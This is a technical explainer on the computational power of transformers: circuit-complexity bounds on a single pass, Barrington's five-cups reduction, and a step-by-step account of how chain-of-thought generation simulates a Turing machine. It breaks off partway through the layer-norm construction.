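# Turing completeness of transformers with chain of thought, and which properties of their output can be decided

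## What are a transformer, a Turing machine and an undecidable question?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, the systems that write text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. One run of the network produces one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Longer text comes from running the network repeatedly on its own output. A single run is a shallow parallel calculation and can solve only a restricted kind of problem. Repeated runs, with no limit on their number, can carry out any computation that a computer can, a property called Turing completeness. As a result, no general method can settle even simple questions about what such systems will eventually output, a limit that Rice's theorem states precisely.

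Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute*, transformers were attractive because training could process all the words of a text at once, with the work spread over many processors. This advantage disappears when the trained network generates text, because each new word depends on the words before it.

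### The generation loop

Autoregressive generation means producing text one token at a time, computing each new token from the prompt and the tokens generated so far. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) define the steps in nearly the same way.

The first step turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vector at position *i* is the sum of one vector that depends on the token and another that depends on *i*, so the same token at two positions gets different vectors.

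The vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, which moves information between positions. Three matrices, whose entries come from training, convert the vector at each position into a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The better the query at position *i* matches the key at position *j*, the more of the value at *j* flows into position *i*:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad (\alpha_{i1},\dots,\alpha_{ii})=S(s_{i1},\dots,s_{ii}),\qquad c_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

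Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, *S* is a function that turns scores into weights adding up to one, and *c* is the result. The sum stops at *j* = *i* because each position in a transformer that generates text can use information only from itself and earlier positions.

A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces every negative entry with zero, then multiplies and adds again. Attention and the feed-forward layer each add their result to the vector they started from. A single pass ends after the last layer, when one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and those scores become probabilities.

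A decoding rule then picks one token, the surrounding software appends it to the text, and the next pass runs on the longer text. A chain of thought is the sequence of intermediate tokens that the model generates and takes back as input before its final answer.

The simplest decoding rule is greedy choice, which always takes the most probable token. The prompt then determines the whole text, and the loop is an ordinary deterministic program. Random sampling instead draws a token according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely candidates. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the pass itself is still deterministic. Only the draw is random, and fixing the random seed makes that deterministic too. The difference matters greatly for proofs, because greedy choice settles whether a given sentence will appear, while sampling only gives it a probability of appearing. If no token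 is ever discarded, that probability is above zero for every sentence that can be formed from the vocabulary.

The loop also needs a rule for stopping. Many theoretical models fix the number of passes in advance, as a function of the prompt's length. A text generator normally stops when it picks a special end token, so the number of passes isn't set beforehand. Only this second kind of loop can match everything a Turing machine does, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that the Turing-machine results require it.

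Real systems have a context window, the largest number of tokens the model can read in a single pass. Theorists mostly ignore this limit and let the text grow indefinitely. In *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) defend this idealisation by arguing that practical windows keep growing and that many differences between models of computation vanish when the maximum length is fixed.

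### Three versions of attention

The function *S* in the formula has three versions, and theorems about transformers depend on which one the author assumes. Suppose a position compares its query with three keys and gets the scores 2, 2 and 0.

Hard attention reads one best-matching position and breaks ties by a fixed rule, say in favour of the leftmost, so the weights are 1, 0 and 0. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among all the best matches, giving ½, ½ and 0. Softmax attention raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives about 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Every position gets some weight under softmax, however poor the match. If the scores are ten times larger, the third weight falls to about one in a billion, and softmax gives almost the same weights as average-hard attention.

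Practical models use softmax. Theorists like the other two because they let the attention layer fetch the value at one chosen position with nothing else mixed in. Strobl and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that average-hard attention is a realistic approximation of trained transformers. The names vary between papers. Pérez and coauthors, whose proof of Turing completeness is among the best known, write "hard attention" for what most later papers call average-hard.

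### Turing machines

Alan Turing described his machine in 1936 as a model of a person calculating with pencil and paper. The version in Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) has an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank, and a head that scans one cell at a time. It also has a finite set of states and a transition table. For one combination of state and scanned symbol, each line of the table gives an action (write a symbol, or move one cell left or right) and the next state. The machine starts with the input on its tape and halts when the table has no line for its current state and scanned symbol.

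A Turing machine with six rules can determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. It starts in the state "even" on the leftmost bit.

| State | Scanned symbol | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | move right | even |
| even | 1 | move right | odd |
| odd | 0 | move right | odd |
| odd | 1 | move right | even |
| even | blank | write 0 | done |
| odd | blank | write 1 | done |

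The machine writes the answer just after the last bit, then halts because no line covers the state "done". If the fifth line were instead "move right" and "even", the machine would run along the blank tape forever whenever the number of 1s is even. A Turing machine therefore computes a partial function, one that may have no value on some inputs.

A transition table is a finite list, so a machine can take it as input. Turing used this to build a universal machine, which takes the encoded table of any other machine and an input, and simulates that machine on the input. A class of systems is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some system in the class computes the same function. A class that can simulate the universal machine meets this condition. Python and the game Minecraft are Turing complete, given unlimited memory, and so is the generation loop if nothing caps its length.

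### Circuits and complexity classes

A Boolean circuit handles inputs of only one length, unlike a Turing machine, which takes inputs of any length. The circuit consists of *n* input bits and a network of gates without cycles. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of the values it receives, and one gate outputs the answer. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer, which is the running time if all gates work in parallel. Circuits are a good model of a transformer's single pass because the number of layers stays the same however long the text is.

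Solving a problem for inputs of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. Theorists usually require the family to be uniform, meaning that a simple algorithm can produce the circuit for length *n*. Strobl and colleagues show that without this requirement, a family could have an arbitrary answer wired in at each length, even if no algorithm can compute those answers.

Five classes of problems matter for transformers. Each contains the one above it.

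| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Do all the a's in a string come before all the b's? |
| TC0 | the same circuits with majority gates added | Are more than half of the bits 1? |
| NC1 | polynomial-size circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of *n*, with at most two inputs per gate | Is this formula, built from "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not", true? |
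| Logarithmic space (L) | Turing machines that may only read their input and have a separate work tape with a number of cells proportional to log *n* | Does a path connect these two points in a network? |
| Polynomial time (P) | Turing machines that halt within a polynomial number of steps | Can this context-free grammar generate this string? |

"Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of *n*. In the AC0 example, the circuit only has to check that no b is directly followed by an a. It can check all neighbouring pairs at once and combine the results with a single AND gate. TC0 circuits can also count, because they have majority gates. To tell whether the number of 1s is odd, a TC0 circuit tests in parallel, for every odd *k*, whether at least *k* bits are 1 and fewer than *k* + 1 are, and combines the results with an OR gate. AC0 circuits provably cannot tell whether the number of 1s is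 odd.

A deterministic machine that halts and uses only logarithmic space runs in polynomial time. Its configuration consists of its state, the positions of its heads and the contents of its work tape. With about log *n* cells to write on, the number of possible configurations is polynomial in *n*. If the machine returned to an earlier configuration, it would repeat itself forever, so it must halt within that many steps.

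A single pass lies in TC0 under realistic assumptions about numerical precision. How much that restricts a transformer depends on whether the larger classes really are larger, and mathematicians have proved this only for the step from AC0 to TC0. The last three examples in the table are among the hardest problems of their classes, so each falls outside the class above if the two classes differ, as nearly everyone believes they do. In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open whether TC0 equals polynomial time. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes it as a central open problem to prove that some explicit problem needs more than polynomial-size TC0 circuits.

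Such statements now need a date. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated results as of October 7, lists forty groups of papers in theoretical computer science, none of them titled as a separation of these classes. Seven weeks later, Aaronson (2026) reported in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. That result does not separate TC0 from any other class, but it is a kind of lower bound that people had failed to prove for decades.

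### Halting and Rice's theorem

All five classes limit some resource, but there are questions that no algorithm can answer even with unlimited time and memory. A yes-or-no question about a collection of inputs is decidable if one algorithm halts with the correct answer on every input. It is semi-decidable if an algorithm confirms every yes but may run forever when the answer is no.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given Turing machine ever halts on a given input. It is semi-decidable, because if the machine halts, we can find out by running it. To prove that it is not decidable, we number all Turing machines by listing their encoded tables in order. We then assume that some machine *H*, given the numbers *i* and *j*, always answers correctly whether machine *i* halts on input *j*. Using *H*, we can build a machine *C* that, on input *i*, runs *H* on the pair (*i*, *i*), then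 loops forever if *H* answers "halts" and halts if *H* answers "runs forever". *C* is a Turing machine, so it has a number *c*. If *C* halts on input *c*, *H* must have answered that it runs forever. If *C* runs forever on *c*, *H* must have answered that it halts. *H* is wrong either way, so no such *H* exists.

It follows that no algorithm can confirm every case in which a machine runs forever. If one existed, we could run it alongside the machine until either the machine halted or the algorithm confirmed that it never would. That would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

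Rice's theorem extends the result from halting to input-output properties, which depend only on which answer a machine gives to each input, with "no answer" counting as one of the possibilities. If some Turing machines have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every Turing machine whether it has the property. For example, "adds one to every number" and "never outputs a 1" are both undecidable. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a machine is built, such as how many lines its transition table has, which can be answered by counting. It also doesn't cover "halts on this input within a thousand steps", which can be decided by simulating the machine for a thousand steps.

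The theorem rules out a single method that works for all machines, but it does not rule out proofs about individual machines. The odd-or-even machine above provably halts on every input, because it moves right at each step until it meets a blank, and the input is finite. Proofs like this depend on understanding how the machine works. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) observes that people mostly knew how well-designed programs worked, or at least how they were supposed to, whereas neural networks compute in ways that we cannot follow. That is a limit on present understanding, and Rice's theorem does not imply that proofs about a particular network are impossible.

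A text generator is therefore one particular program, though an awkward one to analyze. Its weights come from training, and its loop ends only if it generates the end token, which the loop's definition doesn't guarantee. This raises the question of what anyone can prove about everything it will ever write.

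## What can a transformer compute in a single pass?

Because the number of layers doesn't grow with the prompt, theorists can translate a single pass into a Boolean circuit of constant depth. A single pass therefore cannot compute anything that these circuits cannot. The pass always ends, but some questions about its behaviour across all prompt lengths are undecidable.

### From layers to gates

A transformer with log precision stores each internal number using a number of bits proportional to log *n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt. For a million tokens, that might be 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. We also assume that the vector at each position has a fixed length *d*.

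Most of the pass can then be done by table lookup. A circuit can compute any function of *k* bits with one AND gate for each of the $2^k$ possible inputs and, for each output bit, one OR gate that combines the AND gates for the inputs where that bit is 1. If *k* is $c\log_2 n$ for some constant *c*, the table has only polynomially many rows, $n^c$.

An attention score depends on only two vectors, which together hold about 2*d* log *n* bits, so a lookup table of polynomial size can return it. The same table can also return the exponential that softmax needs. There are about *n*²/2 pairs of positions, and all their tables work in parallel. A feed-forward layer needs only one table per position, because its output at each position depends on a single vector. These tables are enough to show that scores and feed-forward layers need only AND, OR and NOT gates, although with *d* in the thousands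 the tables would be enormous, and a circuit that did the multiplications directly would be far smaller.

The weighted average depends on up to *n* vectors at once, so a table for it would have exponentially many rows, and the circuit has to add instead. Suppose the numbers to be added are non-negative integers of $c\log_2 n$ bits. Their total is below $n^{c+1}$, so it can take only polynomially many values, and the circuit can test all of them in parallel. To test whether the total is at least *T*, the circuit feeds each bit with place value $2^i$ into a majority gate $2^i$ times.

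For example, to add 3, 1 and 2 (11, 01 and 10 in binary), a majority gate takes each left-hand bit twice and each right-hand bit once. Six of its nine inputs are 1s, which matches the total. A majority of nine is five, so the gate tests whether the total is at least 5. Adding four constant 0s would raise the threshold to 7. The total is *T* if it passes the test for *T* and fails the test for *T* + 1, as in the odd-or-even circuit. A final table gives the weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights.

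Constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits need majority gates, or something as strong, to simulate a transformer, because an attention layer can compute majority and AC0 circuits provably cannot. If all attention scores are equal, each of the *n* positions gets weight 1/*n*. If the value is 1 wherever the token is a 1 and 0 elsewhere, the weighted average is the fraction of 1s in the prompt, which a feed-forward layer can compare with ½.

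Stacking the circuits for each layer gives a circuit for the whole model. If each layer takes ten levels of gates, a model with a hundred layers takes a thousand, regardless of the prompt's length.

### What attention and precision change

A circuit can simulate hard attention without majority gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022 that a pass with hard attention stays in AC0 even if its numbers are fractions of unlimited precision. The precision doesn't matter because hard attention copies from a single position. In a model where each layer looks up one other position, a vector depends on at most two tokens after one layer, four after two layers and $2^L$ after *L* layers. Only polynomially many vectors can therefore occur, and the circuit can label each with about log *n* bits. To find the best match, the circuit compares all pairs of scores at once,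 and one AND gate per position checks that the position wins all its comparisons.

Transformers that average with constant precision are also limited to AC0. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this model because real systems work with 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. The model rounds after every operation, including each addition within a long sum, whereas most earlier proofs effectively assumed fixed-point addition.

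Rounding makes running totals unreliable for counting. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, a total that grows by 1 at a time gets stuck at 256, because the format cannot represent 257 and rounds it back to 256. More generally, if one running total is at least as large as another, adding the same number to both and rounding cannot reverse their order. A total that receives the same input repeatedly can therefore rise, fall or stop changing, but it cannot cycle through different values, as it would need to do to track whether the number of inputs is odd or even.

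With log precision, a single pass with softmax or average-hard attention can compute only functions in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal proved this for softmax in 2023, and Chiang's 2025 paper placed such transformers in uniform TC0. Where the hardware keeps its sums in 32 bits, log precision also describes real models better than constant precision does, for prompts up to a million tokens. Hardware precision is strictly constant, which might suggest AC0, but a 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough to count to about 16.8 million.

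The translation to TC0 circuits still works if the model's numbers carry polynomially many bits instead of logarithmically many. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* explains that TC0 circuits can add or multiply *n* numbers and approximate exponentials to *N* bits, with a size polynomial in *n* and *N*.

This fails only for exact real numbers. The same paper considers a product of *n* factors, where the *i*-th factor is the square root of the *i*-th prime if input bit *i* is 1, and 1 otherwise. A feed-forward network of depth *d* and width *w* can output this product exactly only if $w^d$ is at least proportional to $2^n$, so a shallow network would have to be exponentially wide. A TC0 circuit can still compute the first million binary digits of the product, so the difficulty comes only from digits that no physical machine would store.

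| Attention | Precision | A single pass lies in | Can such passes solve everything in that class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | any fractions | AC0 | No |
| Average-hard or softmax | constant | AC0 | Yes, if the vectors may grow polynomially with *n* |
| Average-hard or softmax | logarithmic | TC0 | Yes, if the vectors may grow polynomially with *n* |

The theorems in the table are about encoders, which are transformers where every position can read the whole text. They also apply to text generators, because restricting each position to earlier ones only removes terms from the attention sums.

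The last column shows how tight the bounds are. Barceló and colleagues found AC0 problems that no hard-attention transformer can solve. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if such a transformer has no position vectors and attends only backwards, it recognises exactly the patterns definable by first-order statements about token order, such as "no b comes before an a".

For the other two rows, Li and colleagues proved the converse. Long vectors help when precision is logarithmic because they can have one entry per position of the prompt. Each position puts its bit in its own entry, and uniform attention averages the vectors, so the last position holds the whole input in one vector, scaled down by *n*. The feed-forward layers can then imitate a threshold circuit level by level, using two units per gate. If *z* is the weighted sum of the gate's inputs minus its threshold, and the inputs, weights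 and threshold are integers, then max(0, *z* + 1) − max(0, *z*) is 1 when the threshold is met and 0 when it is not.

This converse requires longer vectors for longer prompts, and Li and colleagues' definition allows a different network for every prompt length. A trained model has one set of weights and one vector length. TC0 is still an upper bound on what such a model can compute, but the theorem does not imply that the model can compute everything in TC0.

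### Five cups and a list of instructions

Five cups stand in a row, and each of *n* instructions rearranges them. The task is to decide whether the cups end up in their original order. A person can do this by following the instructions one at a time and remembering only the current arrangement, which is one of 120. This method takes *n* sequential steps, but a single pass through a transformer has only a fixed number of layers.

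The instructions can be combined in parallel because the grouping doesn't affect the result. A circuit can combine instructions 1 and 2 into one rearrangement, 3 and 4 into another, and so on, then combine the results in pairs. A thousand instructions take ten rounds. Each round needs only a small circuit of fixed depth, so the problem lies in NC1. Gates with many inputs can combine log *n* instructions at once, using a table with about $n^7$ rows. The number of rounds then grows more slowly with *n*, but it still grows.

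Nobody knows how to track the five cups through a list of rearrangements in constant depth, and there is good reason to think it can't be done, because the problem is NC1-complete. This means that every problem in NC1 reduces to it by a very simple translation, as David Barrington proved in the 1980s. The translation turns an NC1 circuit into a list of rearrangements, each of which depends on only one input bit. Together, the rearrangements move the cups in a cycle through all five places if the circuit outputs 1, and leave them where they started if it outputs 0.

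The construction goes gate by gate:

- For an input bit, the list has one entry, which is a five-place cycle α if the bit is 1 and "do nothing" if it is 0.
- For a NOT gate, append α⁻¹, the reverse of α. A list that amounted to α now does nothing, and a list that did nothing now amounts to α⁻¹, which is also a five-place cycle.
- For an AND gate, take list *A*, which amounts to α or nothing, and list *B*, which amounts to β or nothing. Write down *A*, then *B*, then *A* undone, then *B* undone. If either list does nothing, the other cancels itself. If both are active, the result is αβα⁻¹β⁻¹.

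An OR gate can be built from AND and NOT gates. The AND step works because αβα⁻¹β⁻¹, called a commutator, can itself be a five-place cycle. Let α send the cup in place 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let β send 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. A cup starting in place 1 moves to 2 under α, then to 1 under β, 5 under α⁻¹ and 3 under β⁻¹. The full sequence also sends 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, so it is a single five-place cycle. Renumbering the places turns any such cycle into any other, so the construction can continue to the next gate.

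An AND gate makes the list at most four times as long, and the entry that a NOT gate adds can merge with its neighbour. A circuit of depth $c\log_2 n$ therefore becomes a list of at most $4^{c\log_2 n}=n^{2c}$ entries, which is polynomial in $n$. This construction fails with four cups or fewer, because repeated commutators eventually leave every cup in place, and TC0 circuits can evaluate those lists.

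A constant-depth majority circuit that tracks five cups would thus solve every problem in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. So if TC0 is smaller than NC1, which has not been proved, no log-precision transformer can track five cups in a single pass for lists of every length.

The theorem is about models that must handle lists of every length. Twenty rounds of pairing are enough for a million instructions, and many language models have more than twenty layers, so the theorem doesn't rule out that such a model gets every list in its context window right. Training might still fail to find this parallel method, and the evidence is discouraging. Li and colleagues trained transformers to compose permutations, to square a number repeatedly and to evaluate circuits. Models that had to answer directly needed a great many layers or failed, while one layer was enough to tell odd from even, a TC0 problem.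 Writing down the arrangement after each instruction removes the difficulty but requires extra tokens.

### Does TC0 differ from NC1?

As of early December 2026, no proof is known that TC0 and NC1 differ, and none that they are equal.

*Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* describes one obstacle to separating TC0 from NC1, which concerns what Razborov and Rudich called natural proofs. Many lower bounds are proved this way, by finding a property that a large share of all functions have, that no function in the weak class has, and that an efficient test can detect. If the weak class is TC0, such a test would distinguish every function in it from a random one, but cryptographers believe that TC0 contains functions for which no efficient test can do this. If they are right, a proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 must use another method.

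AI-generated proofs settled several neighbouring questions in autumn 2026. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's October release, which included a proof that randomness adds no computational power to logarithmic space (L = RL = BPL). Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI followed it with a version in the proof checker Lean. These results equate classes that contain NC1 and have no bearing on whether TC0 equals NC1.

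The November proofs of VP ≠ VNP concern the permanent, which has the same formula as the determinant of a matrix but with every minus sign changed to a plus. According to Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ gates for some constant *c*, and OpenAI's gives an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any polynomial. But these circuits can only add and multiply numbers, while Boolean circuits work on individual bits and may be much stronger. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) states that the result does not imply a Boolean separation.

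The same is true of OpenAI's proof that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least $n^{2.25}/2$ multiplications or divisions. The bound holds for arithmetic circuits, and Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) points out that there is no matching bound for Boolean circuits.

That paper contained a Boolean result that OpenAI had not advertised. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, relays a New Scientist report that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found the first superlinear lower bound on Boolean circuits for a non-trivial problem in the paper. The problem is element distinctness, which asks whether all items in a list are different, and the bound is *n* times a power of log *n*. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) provides a machine-checked link from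 the paper's model to circuits with two-input gates.

This bound cannot separate TC0 from NC1, because element distinctness is in AC0. A constant-depth circuit can compare all pairs of elements at once and combine the results with an OR gate.

A slightly larger bound would be enough, however, if it were for the right problem. Suppose a TC0 circuit could track five cups through *n* instructions with $n^k$ gates. A smaller circuit could then split the list into blocks of $n^{\varepsilon}$ instructions, use a small copy of the original circuit to reduce each block to one rearrangement, and repeat on the results. About 1/ε rounds would leave a single rearrangement, so the depth would still be constant. Each round would use at most $n^{1+\varepsilon(k-1)}$ gates, and a small enough ε brings the exponent as close to 1 as needed. Allender and Koucký published this kind of argument in 2010. A lower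 bound of $n^{1.01}$ gates for this problem, holding for threshold circuits of every constant depth, would therefore prove that TC0 and NC1 differ. The element-distinctness bound grows more slowly than that and is for a different problem.

Experts disagree about how long such questions will stay open. On 24 November, Computational Complexity described P versus NP as still far out of reach. A day later, Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close. The VP ≠ VNP proofs end with diagonalization, the method used to prove that the halting problem is undecidable, and Aaronson expects that this is how they avoid the natural-proofs obstacle.

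The conjecture that TC0 ≠ NC1 could be false. AI systems also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis this autumn, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve logical puzzles, and Aaronson briefly lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result. TC0 ≠ NC1 is a different conjecture, but the support for it is similar, in that many people looked for a fast method and failed to find one.

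### Limits that hold without any conjecture

The five-cups limit is already proven for transformers with hard attention or constant precision. Let each 1 in a string of bits mean "swap the first two cups" and each 0 mean "do nothing". The cups end up in their original order exactly when the number of 1s is even, and AC0 circuits cannot determine whether a string has an even number of 1s. A single pass in AC0 therefore cannot track five cups, or even two, through lists of swaps of every length.

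Log-precision transformers also have an unconditional limit, though it rules out only much harder problems. Uniform TC0 lies inside logarithmic space, and by a classical theorem, machines with polynomial memory can solve strictly more problems than machines with logarithmic memory. One of the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory is deciding whether a formula of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z* …" is true, where the variables are bits. No log-precision transformer can do this in a single pass for formulas of every length. The argument requires uniform circuits, so it assumes that a simple algorithm can compute the model's weights and position vectors.

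In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit that applies much closer to ordinary use. The task is to look up a value in one table, use the result to look up a value in the next, and so on through *L* tables listed in the prompt. A text-generating transformer with *L* layers can do this in one pass only if its width (vector length times number of attention heads times bits of precision) grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the prompt length *n*. An *L*-layer model of fixed width therefore fails once the tables are long enough.

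For any fixed *L*, the task is in AC0, since a circuit can check every possible chain of lookups in parallel. It is hard for a one-pass generator because each position can use only earlier text, and so must condense that text without knowing which entry a later table will select. Kolaitis and Sengupta conclude that encoders are strictly more powerful than generators restricted to one pass, and that generators that may write intermediate tokens are strictly more powerful than those that may not. They also explain that no one has a comparable theorem for encoders because it would imply new lower bounds for a family of constant-depth circuits on which the usual techniques fail.

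## How does a chain of thought let a transformer simulate any Turing machine?

Tracking five cups becomes easy when the model writes down the new arrangement after every instruction, because each pass then has to apply only one instruction. The same approach works for a Turing machine, but the tape may be too long to copy after every step, so the model writes down only what changed. For each step, it generates one token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The vocabulary is finite because a machine has finitely many states and symbols.

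Neither the tape nor the position of the head appears anywhere in the text. Every pass works them out afresh from the record of earlier steps:

1. Add up all the moves so far, which gives the cell where the head is now.
2. Find the last step at which the machine wrote to that cell.
3. Take the symbol it wrote then. If it has never written there, take the input symbol in that cell, or a blank if the input does not reach that far.
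4. Look up the state and the symbol in the transition table, and output the token for the resulting step.

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this as the basic idea behind such proofs. The state is easy to recover because the latest token contains it. The hard part is recovering the symbol under the head.

### Adding one to 1011

The machines in these proofs write a symbol and move in the same step, unlike the odd-or-even machine, which did only one of these per step. The machine below adds one to a binary number. Its head starts on the leftmost bit and runs to the right end. It then moves back left, turning 1s into 0s, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it turns into a 1. Finally, it returns to the right end, over the digits it has just changed.

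| State | Scanned symbol | Write | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seek | 0 | 0 | right | seek |
| seek | 1 | 1 | right | seek |
| seek | blank | blank | left | carry |
| carry | 1 | 0 | left | carry |
| carry | 0 | 1 | right | return |
| carry | blank | 1 | right | return |
| return | 0 | 0 | right | return |
| return | blank | blank | left | done |

With 1011 in cells 0 to 3, the machine takes eleven steps, so the transformer generates eleven tokens.

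| Step | Head on cell | Symbol read | Where the symbol comes from | Token generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | input | seek, 0, right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | input | seek, 1, right |
| 5 | 4 | blank | beyond the input | carry, blank, left |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | step 4 | carry, 0, left |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | step 3 | carry, 0, left |
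| 8 | 1 | 0 | step 2 | return, 1, right |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | step 7 | return, 0, right |
| 10 | 3 | 0 | step 6 | return, 0, right |
| 11 | 4 | blank | step 5 | done, blank, left |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. Steps 9 and 10 show why the model has to find the *last* write to a cell. The prompt still has a 1 in cell 2, and so does the token for step 3. Only the token for step 7 has the 0 that replaced it. If the model took its symbol from the prompt or step 3, the machine would be in state "return" with a 1 under its head. The table has no line for that, so the simulation would stop in the wrong place.

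A few more lines in the table could move the head to the left end of the answer. The model can then print the answer one digit per pass, counting each printed digit as a move to the right and fetching the next digit as before. After the last digit, it outputs the end token.

### How attention recovers the tape

We number the positions in the text from 0, so the prompt occupies positions 0 to 3 and the token for step 1 is at position 4. Let $m_j$ be the move recorded at position *j*: 1 for right, −1 for left and 0 for a prompt token. If *i* is the last position, the head is now on cell $h_i=m_0+\dots+m_i$.

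Attention averages values and cannot add them, so when all *i* + 1 positions get equal scores, it returns the average move, $h_i/(i+1)$. The model does this at every position, so position *j* holds $h_j/(j+1)$. The machine writes before it moves, so the step at position *j* wrote to cell $w_j=h_j-m_j$.

Suppose for now that the model can get rid of the denominators. The search for the last write then takes one attention layer, with this query and key:

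$$q_i=\Big(h_i,\;1,\;\tfrac{1}{2(i+1)}\Big),\qquad k_j=\big(2w_j,\;-w_j^2,\;j\big)$$

$$q_i\cdot k_j \;=\; h_i^2-(h_i-w_j)^2+\frac{j}{2(i+1)}$$

The term $h_i^2$ is the same for every *j*, so it does not affect which position scores highest. The squared difference is 0 wherever the machine wrote to the current cell and at least 1 everywhere else. The last term grows with *j* but stays below ½, so it gives the latest of several matches the highest score but is too small to lift a position for a different cell above a match.

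Before step 9, for example, the last position is 11 and the head is on cell 2. Steps 3 and 7 wrote to this cell, and their tokens are at positions 6 and 10. Without the shared $h_i^2$ term, their scores are 6/24 = 0.25 and 10/24 ≈ 0.42. The highest score for any other cell is −1 + 11/24 ≈ −0.54, from step 8. Attention therefore copies the 0 that the machine wrote in step 7.

Attention returns a value even if no position matches, so the model copies $w_j$ along with the symbol, and the feed-forward layer checks whether $w_j$ equals $h_i$. Both are whole numbers, and if *d* is their difference, then max(0, *d* + 1) − 2 max(0, *d*) + max(0, *d* − 1) is 1 when *d* = 0 and 0 otherwise. Prompt tokens count as visits to cell 0 that wrote nothing.

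When the search finds no earlier write, the model fetches the input symbol with another attention calculation, using query $(h_i, 1)$ and key $(2j, -j^2)$. The score is highest at *j* = $h_i$. In step 4 this fetches the 1 at position 3 of the prompt. In step 5 it fetches position 4, which holds a generated token, so the feed-forward layer substitutes a blank.

The transition table is the easiest part. One block of entries in the vector represents the state, with a 1 for the current state and 0 for the others, and a similar block represents the symbol. If *a* is the entry for "carry" and *b* the entry for the symbol 1, then max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) is 1 only when the machine is in state "carry" and reads a 1. The table has eight lines, each handled by one such unit. The final matrix gives the active unit's token the highest score, and greedy choice picks that token.

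Simulating one step of a Turing machine thus requires an average, a few lookups and a small table. A constant-depth pass can do all of this, so the limits on a single pass don't prevent a transformer from simulating the machine. The steps happen one after another because each pass reads the token produced by the previous pass.

### Getting rid of the denominators

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019) gave the first proof of this kind in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*. Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024) restate it in *Transformers and Turing Machines* for models that generate tokens. The queries and keys above follow their version. The position vectors contain 1/(*i* + 1), 1, *i* and *i*².

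These numbers let the model divide with a lookup. A query $(h_i/(i+1),\,1/(i+1))$ and a key $(2j,-j^2)$ give the score $(2h_ij-j^2)/(i+1)$, which is highest at $j = h_i$. The model then copies $j$ from that position, which gives it $h_i$ without the denominator. The tape in this proof starts at cell 0, so the head's cell number is always the number of some position in the text.

The weakness is that *i* and *i*² grow without limit. Practical transformers also use layer normalisation (layer norm). In its simplest form, layer norm subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, then divides the resulting vector by its length. Every vector then has length 1, so the model cannot pass on a number as large as *i*.

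Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, used layer norm itself to remove the denominators. Their layer-norm hash turns two numbers into a vector of four:

$$\phi(x,y)=\text{layer norm}(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y)=\frac{(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y)}{\sqrt{2x^2+2y^2}}$$

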